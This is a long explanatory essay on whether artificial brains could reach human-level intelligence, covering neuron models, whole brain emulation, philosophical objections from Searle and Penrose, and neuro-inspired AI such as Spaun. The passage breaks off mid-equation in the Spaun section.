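# Can Artificial Brains Reach Human-Level Intelligence?

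## What an artificial brain is, and what it would have to do

An artificial brain is a computer model of neurons and their connections, meant to reproduce what a brain does. Some researchers try to copy a particular brain, cell by cell, from measurements of it. Others design new machines using general principles of how brains work, an approach called neuro-inspired design. In both cases, the question is whether a machine organised like a brain could think as well as a person.

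The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described networks of simple model neurons that could carry out logical operations. In 1951 Marvin Minsky and Dean Edmonds built a small learning network out of vacuum tubes and motorised dials. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the modern programme of copying a whole brain in a 2008 roadmap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews developments since then and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on that goal.

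### Neurons, synapses and what changes them

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and 16 billion are in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. *Neuronal Dynamics*, a standard textbook by Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, divides a typical neuron into three parts by function: the dendrites, branches that collect incoming signals; the soma, or cell body, which combines them; and the axon, a thin fibre that carries the output to other cells.

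That output is a spike, a voltage pulse of about 100 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) that lasts one or two milliseconds. The spikes of a given neuron look much alike, so their number and timing carry the information, not their shape. This makes simple models of neurons possible, because a modeller can ignore the shape of each pulse and keep only its time.

A synapse is where the axon of one neuron meets the dendrite or soma of another. In the most common kind, a spike arriving along the axon makes it release a chemical into a tiny gap. Receptors on the far side detect the chemical and open channels, charged atoms flow in, and the voltage of the receiving cell shifts. An excitatory synapse makes that cell more likely to fire, and an inhibitory one makes it less likely. A single neuron in the cortex often connects to more than 10,000 others.

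Synapses also change with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds. For example, a synapse that has just carried a burst of spikes may briefly become weaker or stronger. Other changes last for hours or days, and most neuroscientists think these are the basis of learning and memory. Under one common rule for lasting changes, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse strengthens when the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens when the receiving neuron fires first. Over days and weeks, neurons also grow new branches and drop connections they no longer use.

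Neuromodulation acts more broadly. A neuron releases a chemical such as dopamine or serotonin, which reaches a whole population of cells and changes how readily they fire, or how strongly their synapses work, for a fraction of a second to several minutes. The same circuit can therefore respond quite differently to the same input. This is one reason a connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses, does not by itself determine what a brain will do.

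### A neuron as an equation

The usual starting point for a large model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. EPFL's *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a chapter from the online edition of the same textbook, derives it from an elementary electrical circuit. The membrane around a neuron is a good insulator, so it stores charge as a capacitor does. It is not a perfect insulator, so the charge slowly leaks away, as through a resistor. Whatever current comes in must either charge the membrane or leak out, and writing that down gives

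τ · du/dt = −(u − u₀) + R · I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the membrane at time t, and du/dt is its rate of change. The resting voltage, u₀, is about −65 millivolts. I(t) is the current flowing in from other neurons or an experimenter's electrode, and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ is R multiplied by the membrane's capacitance, and it sets how fast the effect of an input fades. It is around 10 milliseconds for a typical neuron. The first term on the right pulls the voltage back towards rest, and the second drives it away.

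Two rules complete the model. When the voltage u reaches a threshold, θ, the neuron fires and the program records the time. The voltage then immediately drops to a reset value below the threshold, and the equation applies again.

A small example shows the effect of the leak. According to Gerstner and colleagues, one excitatory input spike raises the voltage by about 1 millivolt, and the threshold is 20 to 30 millivolts above rest. If the threshold is 20 millivolts and four input spikes arrive together every millisecond, the first four raise the voltage to 4 millivolts above rest. Over the next millisecond about a tenth of that leaks away, leaving 3.6, and the next four spikes raise it to 7.6. The next four groups raise it to 10.9, 13.9, 16.5 and 19.0. The seventh group raises it to 21.2, past the threshold, and the neuron fires, 6 milliseconds after the first input and after 28 input spikes.

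If the same spikes arrive one per millisecond, the voltage levels off at about 10.5 millivolts, where the leak cancels each new spike. The neuron never fires, however long the input continues. So even this simple unit responds to the timing of its inputs as well as their number. Gerstner and colleagues estimate that a real neuron needs about 20 to 50 input spikes within a short window to fire.

### How much detail

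The integrate-and-fire neuron is one of several neuron models that differ in biological detail. The units of ordinary artificial neural networks, the kind behind today's language models, are less detailed. Each unit adds up weighted inputs and passes on a single number instead of spikes. That number at best resembles a firing rate.

Point-neuron models produce spikes but ignore the cell's shape. The integrate-and-fire model needs the least computation of these, at 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time, according to figures collected by Zanichelli and colleagues. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 after experiments on the squid giant axon, simulates the sodium and potassium currents that produce a spike. It needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, but it reproduces the form of real spikes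 and the behavior of a neuron's threshold, which the simpler model assumes.

A multi-compartment model divides a neuron into connected segments, each with its own voltage. A single dendrite can then generate a local spike that never reaches the soma, which a point neuron cannot represent. Modellers have used thousands of segments for one cell, though two to five may be enough for many purposes.

Molecular dynamics, at the most detailed end of the range, tracks individual atoms. Typical runs cover picoseconds or nanoseconds of simulated time, and even those on powerful hardware reach only a few microseconds, whereas an ion channel may take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Nobody seriously proposes to simulate a brain this way. The method is useful mainly for providing parameters for coarser models.

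Nobody knows yet at what level a brain must be modeled to produce intelligence. Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a strictly empirical question, to be settled by building models at different levels and comparing them with living animals.

### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues, following Sandberg and Bostrom, distinguish simulations from emulations. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may work differently inside. An emulation matches the outputs by reproducing their internal causes at a stated level of detail.

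Their example is a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, trained on one person's diary. It may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains so little information that a great many different brain states could have produced it, and fitting the model more closely to the text cannot identify the right one.

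Anyone who claims to have emulated a brain has to state the level of detail, because a model can emulate a brain at one level and only simulate it at another. For example, a network of integrate-and-fire neurons might emulate a brain at the level of spikes and connections but only simulate what happens inside each cell, since its neurons have no ion channels and fire because a rule makes them fire when they cross a threshold.

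The use of "brain simulation" is not quite settled, even in the work of Schons, who led the 2025 review. His *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* describes large language models as very successful brain simulations, but his *Building Brains on a Computer* says they are not brain simulators, because their architecture is unlike the brain's. The two works differ only in how they use the term. The definition above requires only matching outputs, so under it a language model is a partial simulation of what people do with words.

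How much must a model contain before it counts as an emulation? On the project's website, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set the bar for what they call a minimal brain emulation:

- it covers approximately all the neurons of the brain;
- it rests on an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses;
- it includes different types of cell;
- its neurons are at least point neurons;
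- it runs at a time resolution fine enough for spikes.

A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate. How faithfully it predicts the behaviour of the real brain is a separate measurement.

The list includes neither plasticity nor neuromodulation. A minimal emulation could therefore have fixed synapses and be unable to learn anything lasting, which would make it a poor candidate for human-level intelligence, whatever its value to neuroscience. The working definition in Schons's guide is much stricter, adding multi-compartment neurons, the growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, cells other than neurons, and a virtual body. Schons concedes in the essay that there is no official list of necessary parts. His own shorter list includes plasticity and modulatory systems such as hormones, and he knows of no existing model that has everything on it.

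Here "whole brain" means at least 90% of a brain's neurons, the threshold in the full text of the 2025 review. On the website, the threshold is 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The difference is larger than it looks because the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons in about a tenth of its volume. A model of a human brain could leave out 8.6 billion neurons, more than half of those in the cortex, and still meet the 90% threshold, but the website's volume condition would exclude it.

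### Human-level intelligence, and three claims about it

Human-level intelligence is the ability to do the full range of mental tasks that people do, about as well as people do them. These tasks include proving a theorem, planning a journey, sensing that a friend is upset and thinking of a good joke. A machine that excels at only half of them does not qualify. Intelligence in this sense is separate from consciousness, which means having experiences. An observer could establish that an artificial brain had human-level intelligence without knowing whether it felt anything.

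Arguments about artificial brains often conflate three claims that can be true or false separately. The weakest is that an artificial brain could be intelligent in principle, meaning that nothing in physics or the nature of thought rules it out. A stronger claim is that building one is a practical way to reach human-level intelligence, and this depends on microscopes, computers, money and time. The strongest is that no other kind of machine can reach human-level intelligence.

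Forecasts suggest that building an artificial brain is not a hopeless engineering project. The Allen Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Seattle, reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of the zebrafish and fruit fly brains in three to eight years, and of a human brain probably in a few decades. But these forecasts come from people who work in the field, and the human one depends on an unprecedented financial commitment. Other approaches could also reach human-level intelligence before then.

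Aeroplanes, which fly without feathers or flapping wings, are the familiar counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires a brain-like machine. Language models are a more direct one. They already outperform people at many cognitive tasks, as Schons notes in his guide, and they do so without brain-like mechanisms. This is strong evidence that those tasks don't require a brain-like machine, but the claim could still hold for tasks that machines do badly. If intelligence did require an artificial brain, and building one proved impractical, there would be no workable route to human-level machine intelligence.

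There are four main positions on whether artificial brains can reach human-level intelligence. The emulation argument is that a copy that reproduced the causes of a person's behaviour in enough detail would also reproduce the behaviour, and so would be as intelligent as the person. Advocates of neuro-inspired design hold that using the brain's working principles is enough, without copying any particular brain. The computer scientist David Gelernter objects that such machines capture only the analytical part of human intelligence, the focused end of a "cognitive spectrum" that runs through free association to dreaming. Others regard building an artificial brain as the first experiment that could test the question, in the spirit of the physicist Richard Feynman's remark "What I cannot create, I do not understand" (quoted by Schons).

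## The case that a faithful copy of a brain would share its intelligence

The emulation argument implies that engineers could copy a person's intelligence without a theory of intelligence. If reproducing the causes of the person's behaviour is enough, they need to know only what the brain's parts are, how they connect, and how each one responds to the others.

### The right sort of answer

The voltage across a neuron varies smoothly, whereas a digital computer moves between separate states. This difference seems at first to rule out a faithful copy of a brain on a digital computer. Turing (1950) addressed the problem in the paper that introduced the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He accepted that the nervous system does not work in discrete steps, and that a small error in information about the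 size of an impulse arriving at a neuron could make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it.

Turing answered by considering a simpler continuous machine, the differential analyser, a calculating device of his day. If someone asks it for the value of π, it gives a slightly inaccurate figure, and a digital computer cannot predict exactly which one. But the computer can give the right sort of answer by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

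This removes an objection but does not show how to build anything. The computer in the example imitates the analyser's outputs without copying its workings, so it is a simulation and not an emulation. Precision matters again when copying the workings, because the computer has to round every voltage it stores. But each extra binary digit halves the rounding error, and sixteen digits divide the 100 millivolts of a spike into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts (millionths of a volt). *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) puts the background noise in recordings of the brain's electrical fields at tens of microvolts, and a brain could hardly depend on differences much finer than its own noise.

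### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this argument in his 1988 book *Mind Children* by imagining a robot surgeon that turns a living brain into a program a little at a time. In the version described in *Dualism Through Reductionism*, the patient is awake, and the surgeon begins with a clump of about 100 neurons near the brain's surface. It measures their structure and chemistry without damaging them, writes a program that models the clump, and gives the program the same inputs the real cells receive. The patient and surgeon then check that the program is accurate.

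Next the patient gets a button that, while held down, makes electrodes override the real neurons and sends the program's output to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it several times and should feel no difference. The surgeon then makes the connection permanent, removes the unused tissue and moves on to the next clump. A human brain contains about 860 million clumps of that size. At the end the skull is empty, and the patient, who never lost consciousness, is running on a computer.

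If the rest of the brain receives the same signals from the program as it did from the tissue, it will do what it would have done anyway. This holds for every clump, so the patient's behaviour never changes, even once no neurons remain. Anyone who thinks that intelligence disappears during the replacement has to explain how it can do so while the patient still solves the same problems.

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 1990, found the passage horrific and doubted that the patient's report was good evidence. He argued that people may not notice losing a small piece of brain, and that as more of the brain goes, less of the person is left to notice anything. He is right about the button, because a patient would probably feel nothing if the surgeon simply switched off 100 neurons, so feeling nothing is poor evidence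 that the program works.

The surgeon can get better evidence by comparing the program's outputs with those of the cells at the edge of the clump. Outsiders can also give the patient problems to solve after each stage. Those tests might miss a gradual loss of awareness, which worried Penrose, but they would catch a gradual loss of ability. The story assumes that someone can write an accurate program for each clump, and that small mismatches do not add up over 860 million replacements.

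In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) predicted that the fastest progress toward machine intelligence would come from robotics, with engineers adding abilities to machines a few at a time, much as evolution did with animals. He saw brain replacement as a way for people who wanted to keep up with those machines to do so, not as the way machines would become intelligent.

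### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers turned these ideas into an explicit argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reasons from three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be artificial intelligence of at least human level.

He concludes that human-level artificial intelligence, meaning AI at least as intelligent as an average person, will exist within centuries unless a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention stops it.

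Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to fit that definition. Anyone who denies premise 1 would have to hold that something nonphysical changes what the brain's neurons do. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence for this strong version of it. Even if consciousness helps cause behaviour, he adds, an artificial system might be able to reproduce its role. He does not call the matter settled, because so little is known about the brain.

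Premise 2 holds only if a computer can in principle reproduce what the brain does and people can make one do so. The first condition has strong support. According to *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can simulate any physical system whose defining equations are known. *Free Agency and Determinism* quotes Lloyd as saying that computers can simulate the known laws of physics, so they can in principle simulate a brain, whether or not anyone knows how to do it in practice.

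The practical part of the argument is much weaker. Chalmers extrapolates from the steady growth in knowledge of biological machines, to which he sees no limit. The guarantee from physics helps little here, because it applies to a simulation that follows every particle, which is infeasible for a brain. A feasible emulation has to leave out almost all of the physics, and no general theorem shows that it would still behave like a brain.

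Premise 3 is close to true by definition, although it looks like the boldest of the three. Chalmers counts a model as an emulation only if it reproduces the internal processes in enough detail to approximately replicate the person's behavior. If a model had every neuron in place but produced only babble, it would not yet be an emulation, so it would not refute premise 3. If the argument fails in practice, it will therefore almost certainly be because premise 2 fails.

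The argument also applies only up to human-level intelligence. Chalmers observes that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make the emulation more intelligent. Exceeding the human level would take something else, such as faster hardware or changes to the copied brain.

### Copying without understanding

Engineers normally have to know how a machine works before they can build one. Sandberg and Bostrom think brain emulation could be an exception, and computer emulators show why. To write software that makes a modern laptop behave like a computer from the 1980s, a programmer needs to know what the old processor does with each instruction and how its memory works. The laptop will then run any chess program written for the old machine, and play just as well, even if the programmer has never seen it and cannot play chess.

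For a brain, the equivalent is a database of its parts and connections, together with the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish this detailed knowledge from functional understanding, which is knowing why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. Their example is rhythms in which many neurons fire together. Suppose the brain uses these rhythms to bind an object's features into a single concept. Modellers would not need to know this or program the rhythms. If the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, a correct model of these will produce them. In the same way, researchers could have a complete description of the parts and still not know how they give rise to intelligence.

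There is no agreed theory of how people understand a sentence or come up with an idea, and the main attraction of copying a brain is that it would not have to wait for one. But copying still requires some theory. Someone has to decide which of the brain's countless properties to measure, and Sandberg and Bostrom concede that this takes a broad understanding of how the low-level parts work. Researchers would also need to know something about what a healthy brain does as a whole to tell whether the copy was working.

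Sandberg and Bostrom list several grades of success in copying a brain. A "species generic" emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and can learn as people do. An individual emulation also resembles one particular person more than anyone else, and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. An emulation at a further grade can fill a social role, for example by doing everything that some ordinary job requires. Human-level intelligence requires general abilities rather than a particular person's memories, so a copy that had none of the original person's childhood memories could still qualify if it kept, or could relearn, the language and knowledge that adults rely on.

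### Whether simulated thinking is thinking

The philosopher John Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain but denied that the simulation would have a mind. In 1980 he wrote that there was no more reason to expect understanding from simulated neurons than to expect a simulated rainstorm to get anyone wet. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes laid out like the synapses in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces correct answers in Chinese, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

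Even if Searle is right, he has given no reason to expect the copy to be less able. A program running on a dry computer lacks wetness, which is a physical effect, but it can still produce the results of reasoning. A simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, and if a simulated mathematician proved a theorem, other mathematicians could check the proof and use it. Penrose, in The New York Review of Books, describes Searle as holding that the program would have no awareness or understanding, yet could in principle control a robot exactly as a human could.

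Chalmers sets the objection aside by defining intelligence entirely in terms of behaviour and dispositions to behave. A reader who reserves the word "intelligent" for beings that understand can reject that definition, but the machine can do the same things either way. Turing made a similar point about people. He noted that nobody can feel another person's thoughts, and that instead of arguing about it we politely assume everyone thinks.

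In 1981, Ned Block objected that a machine could behave intelligently for the wrong reasons. He imagined one that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and looks up what to say next. It would talk like a person with nothing inside it resembling thought. This is a good reason to distrust a match in outputs alone, but an emulation also has the brain's internal organisation. Chalmers argues that a system with both would also share the brain's consciousness and understanding, though human-level intelligence does not depend on whether he is right.

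### Whether a computer can have human insight

Penrose's objection concerns ability. He holds that conscious thought relies on physical processes that no computer can calculate, so a brain running as a program would lack genuine insight however fast the hardware. Some mathematical procedures have definite results but can't be carried out by any program. Penrose suggests that the laws of physics at work in the brain may be of this kind.

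Penrose's case, like an earlier one by the philosopher J. R. Lucas, draws on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any set of formal rules that is rich enough for arithmetic and never leads to a contradiction cannot prove some true statement. A mathematician who knows that the rules are free of contradiction can see that the statement is true, and so seems able to do something the rules cannot. A computer program amounts to a set of formal rules, so the same reasoning applies to any program. Lucas and Penrose conclude that no program matches the human mind.

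Turing had already considered this argument, using a related theorem of his own. For any question-answering machine, one can describe a second machine and ask the first whether the second will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the second machine bears the right relation to the first, the first must answer wrongly or never answer at all. Turing granted that every machine has this limitation, but replied that nobody had proved that people are free of it. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine cannot answer does not show that people are superior to all machines, since another machine may well answer it.

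Another gap in the argument is its assumption that the mathematician knows the rules contain no contradiction. That may be reasonable for a short list of axioms, but the rules that describe a whole human brain would run to trillions of details, and people often contradict themselves. A mathematician shown a program that emulated her own brain would have no way to know that it was free of contradiction, so she could not claim to see that its Gödel statement is true.

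Physics also counts against Penrose's argument. Quantum effects inside neurons are the usual candidate for what computers lack. Sandberg and Bostrom report estimates that delicate quantum states in the brain would break down within 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate. Supporters reply that some mechanism may protect these states. Even then, Penrose's argument would require new physics that operates in the brain, because a conventional computer can eventually calculate anything that an ordinary quantum computer can.

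Chalmers points out that even if Penrose is right, engineers might build a device that used the same physical process, and Penrose himself allows that an adequate simulation would have to do so. His objection would still rule out an artificial brain that runs as a program on an ordinary computer, which is how almost everyone in the field imagines one. The best evidence for the objection would be a mental task that people can do and no program ever could, but nobody has found a clear example.

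### Noise, chaos and the exact copy

A more ordinary difficulty is that brains are noisy. Synapses sometimes fail to pass on a signal, and a handful of molecules can determine whether a gene switches on. Small differences can also grow. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that two almost identical starting states soon lead to quite different activity. If the gap between a brain and its copy doubled every 10 milliseconds, an initial error of one part in a billion would reach full size after 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds. No measurement could be precise enough to keep the copy's activity matched to the brain's.

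So nobody can make a copy that does exactly what the original does, but the original is subject to the same noise. If a person could live through the same morning twice with slightly different noise, some of their neurons' spikes and then some of their words would differ, but they would be equally intelligent both times. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that the copy behave as the original might have behaved, which is Turing's standard for π applied to a whole brain. If the model's errors are smaller than the brain's own noise, its activity is in practice indistinguishable from one possible continuation of the original's. Where noise is useful to the brain, the program can add random numbers.

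The comparison with noise is limited, because noise partly averages out, whereas a mistake in a model may push the same way every time. For example, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with a threshold 20 millivolts above rest stays silent if a steady input holds it at 19.5. If the modellers have made all its synapses 3 per cent too strong, the same input carries it to about 20.1 millivolts, and it fires repeatedly. An error of that size could easily go unnoticed in the noise of a single synapse and still change what a circuit does, so a good emulation has to be free of bias as well as precise.

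*Large-Scale Brain Simulation and Disorders of Consciousness* argues more narrowly that modellers can extract general regularities and simulate a typical brain, but cannot simulate a specific one, because the brain's parts interact in ways that look random. That would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to preserve a particular person, but it matters much less for human-level intelligence, since a typical human brain has it.

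### Turing's Wager

A computer can run the brain's rules only if someone discovers them, and watching behaviour may be a hopeless way to do that. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, that took a sixteen-figure number and returned another within two seconds. In a challenge now known as Turing's Wager, he defied anyone to learn enough from the outputs to predict the result for an untried number, and suggested that even a thousand years would not be enough.

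Some arithmetic shows why he was confident. There are about 10¹⁶ sixteen-figure numbers, and trying them all at two seconds each would take about 600 million years. Guessing the program is no easier. Even if each unit of storage held only one binary digit, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. That number has 302 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

Turing used the example to defend the idea that people are machines. Some critics held that no set of rules governs human behaviour. He replied that failing to find such rules is no evidence that they don't exist, since even a small program's rules can be impossible to work out from its replies. In *The difficult legacy of Turing's wager*, Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017) draw a more pessimistic lesson, arguing that if nobody can work out a program of 1,000 units from its replies, a full mathematical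 description of the brain is much further off than enthusiasts suppose.

Mapping a system's structure seems to avoid the need to guess how it works from its behavior. An engineer who could open the Manchester machine, read its 1,000 units and look up what each instruction does could copy the program in an afternoon and run it elsewhere without knowing what it was for. Brain emulation follows the same strategy, which is why its proponents want to cut brains up and map them instead of only recording what people say and do.

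Thwaites and colleagues agree that measurements from inside the brain narrow the search for its equations and that supercomputers speed it up, but they doubt that either will ever complete it. Someone still has to propose the equations, and there are few proposals to test for abilities such as recognising a face or understanding speech. "Morality", "consciousness" and "ego" are among the most popular searches in the *Kymata Atlas*, a University of Cambridge database of brain equations, but nobody has an equation for any of them.

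This is a strong argument against trying to write down what the brain computes, but a weaker one against copying the brain. Copying requires equations for neurons and synapses, not for morality, and neurons and synapses are far simpler and can be studied one at a time in a dish.

But the wager still applies on a smaller scale. Unlike a program listing, a brain map has no manual that gives the effect of each part. Two synapses that look the same may differ in strength, depending on molecules that the map doesn't show. Zanichelli and colleagues report that inferring function from structure remains unsolved, and that many different settings of a model often fit recordings of neural activity equally well. To choose among those settings, researchers have to switch some neurons on or off and see how others respond. Being able to do this makes their problem much more tractable than that of Turing's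 investigator, who could only type in numbers and read the replies, but it is not yet solved. The wager was in any case about how long the search would take, and Thwaites and colleagues do not claim that modelling the brain is impossible.

### The level of detail and the making of the copy

Copying a brain's parts and their interactions is possible only if the copier can ignore detail below some scale. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation, meaning that large-scale events follow their own rules and don't depend on exactly what happens at smaller scales. For example, an emulator of a computer can ignore the paths of individual electrons because the computer's logic depends on whether a voltage counts as a 0 or a 1. Turbulent fluids lack scale separation, so predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too.

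Nobody knows for certain which of these the brain resembles. Stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision about what it senses, so small disturbances do not always fade. If there is no level below which the brain's details can safely be ignored, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible. Premise 2 would then fail in practice, but the brain could still be a machine.

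They expect to find a level of detail below which an emulation need not go, perhaps at the synapse, where a simple rule for how signals change its strength might replace a model of its chemistry. At their 2007 workshop in Oxford, they asked experts how much detail an emulation would need. Most chose levels ranging from networks of spiking neurons, through models with ion channels and electrical currents, to models that also track chemical concentrations inside cells. Two participants thought a coarser model would be enough, while two others thought early emulations might have to include the states of protein complexes and their positions in the cell. This was an informal poll of people interested in the project, and the options they favoured differ enormously in what someone would have to measure.

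Making the copy is a separate problem from choosing the level of detail. It requires scanning an entire brain finely enough, turning the images into a working model with the right settings for every part, and running that model on a computer that can handle it. Even if a certain level of detail would suffice, microscopes might be unable to capture it across a whole brain, or they might capture the structure well but not the strengths of the synapses.

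## The case for borrowing the brain's principles, and whether intelligence needs them

Advocates of neuro-inspired design hope that intelligence comes from a fairly small set of mechanisms that neuroscientists can identify. They would not have to measure every synapse, but somebody would have to understand why the brain works, which researchers trying to emulate the brain hope to avoid.

### What AI has taken from the brain

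In their 1943 paper, McCulloch and Pitts treated a neuron as a switch that is either on or off. A model neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it fires only when both are active, and "or" if one active input is enough. If inputs can also block firing, a large enough network of these units can evaluate any finite logical formula. The model was badly wrong as a description of the nervous system, and the science historian Matthew Cobb calls it "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*. But the idea that many simple connected units can compute has lasted.

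The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that pathways in the brain strengthen with use. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that gave each connection an adjustable number, or weight. It read holes punched in a card, predicted whether the next hole would be on the left or the right, and changed its weights based on whether it was correct. Around the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that a cat's visual system passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Kunihiko Fukushima and later Yann LeCun used that arrangement in convolutional networks, which detect the edges in a picture and then combine them into larger shapes such as ears and faces.

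Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the brain was still a useful source of algorithms, though they treated biological plausibility as a guide, not a requirement. One of their examples was DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which stored moments from past games and kept retraining on random samples of them. The hippocampus, a brain structure needed for forming new memories, similarly replays recent experiences during rest. By 2015 the program had learned 49 games using only the pixels and the score, and on more than half of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score.

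Other essential ideas came from elsewhere. Backpropagation, the method that trains nearly all modern networks by working out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly, did not come directly from neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine. Neuroscience's influence is less clear for attention, the mechanism by which a language model gives some parts of a text more weight than others. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2023) describes the inspiration as loose, whereas *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) counts attention among the specific insights that AI took from neuroscience. Either way, the brain has been a good source of ideas, but that does not mean engineers could only have found them there.

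### NeuroAI and the Thousand Brains theory

The 2023 paper is a manifesto for NeuroAI, research that draws on the brain for ingredients of intelligence that AI still lacks. Its 27 authors include LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. They point out that game-playing programs like DeepMind's can fail badly if someone changes the rules slightly or alters a few pixels. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam.

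Zador and colleagues argue for starting with animals because abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, while the circuits for sensing and moving have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. They infer that matching an animal is most of the work, and that the step from there to human-level intelligence would be much smaller. AI has since developed in nearly the opposite order. Programs that can prove theorems arrived before robots that can reliably clear a table, so at least some abstract reasoning does not have to be built on an animal's skills.

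The 2026 paper grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop of about seventy people in August 2025. It identifies three gaps in current AI: dealing with the physical world, learning continuously, and using energy and data efficiently. Its proposals for continuous learning are the most specific. Most deployed models stop learning when their training ends. A program can look up new documents, but this does not change what the model has learned, and further training can damage older knowledge.

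The brain seems to avoid this by having two memory systems. The hippocampus records single episodes quickly, and the cortex changes slowly. During sleep the hippocampus replays these episodes, and the cortex gradually absorbs what they have in common without losing what it learned before. Chemicals such as dopamine also influence when synapses change and by how much. A 2026 paper by Zador and colleagues sets out a research plan for AI systems with several memories working at different speeds, and they expect the first within five years. They acknowledge that enlarging present systems may well keep producing gains, and that neuroscientists still dispute one of their favoured principles, the idea that each level of the cortex predicts its input and passes on only the errors.

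Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta, has a more definite theory of the principle. In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, he proposes that the cortex consists of many thousands of similar columns, each of which learns models of whole objects. A column that receives touch from one fingertip tracks where that fingertip is on a coffee cup, and so learns where the cup's features are. When several fingers touch the cup at once, their columns can share which objects match their input and identify the cup faster than one column could alone, a process Hawkins calls voting.

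Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, including Hawkins, tested the first software built on this theory in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025). The program, called Monty, moves a sensor over three-dimensional models of household objects to identify each object and its orientation. It generalised well, and voting made it faster. This supports the theory, but recognising household objects is a small part of what people do.

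### Spaun, one model for eight tasks

The most ambitious attempt to get varied behaviour out of brain-like parts is still Spaun, short for Semantic Pointer Architecture Unified Network. Eliasmith and six colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented it in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). Spaun has 2.5 million spiking neurons. Stewart and Eliasmith (2014), in *Large-Scale Synthesis of Functional Spiking Neural Circuits*, put its connections at 60 billion, or 24,000 per neuron. Before Spaun, other groups had simulated up to a reported 100 billion neurons, but those simulations did not perform a range of recognisable tasks.

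Spaun's input is a series of images, 28 pixels by 28, of handwritten or typed characters. Each appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length. Its output is the movement of a simulated arm, with mass and inertia, that writes the answer. The letter A and a digit tell it which of eight tasks to do:

- copy a handwritten digit in the same style;
- recognise a digit and write it in Spaun's own style;
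- find out by trial and error which of three choices pays best;
- repeat a list of digits;
- count on from one number by another;
- say which digit is at a given place in a list, or where a given digit is;
- work out a rule from examples, such as 0074 → 74 and 0024 → 24, and apply it to 0014;
- complete a pattern such as 1 2 3, 5 6 7, 3 4 ?.

The same network does all eight tasks, in any order, and nobody adjusts it between tasks. A model of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions, routes information between the other parts. When Spaun repeats a list, for example, it sends each incoming digit to memory, then sends the memory's contents to the arm when a question mark appears.

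### How neurons can hold a number

To do any of this, Spaun has to represent quantities with cells that produce only spikes. Its designers used a method called the Neural Engineering Framework. Suppose that a group of neurons has to represent a number x between −1 and 1. Neuron i fires at the rate

aᵢ = Gᵢ(αᵢeᵢx + bᵢ)

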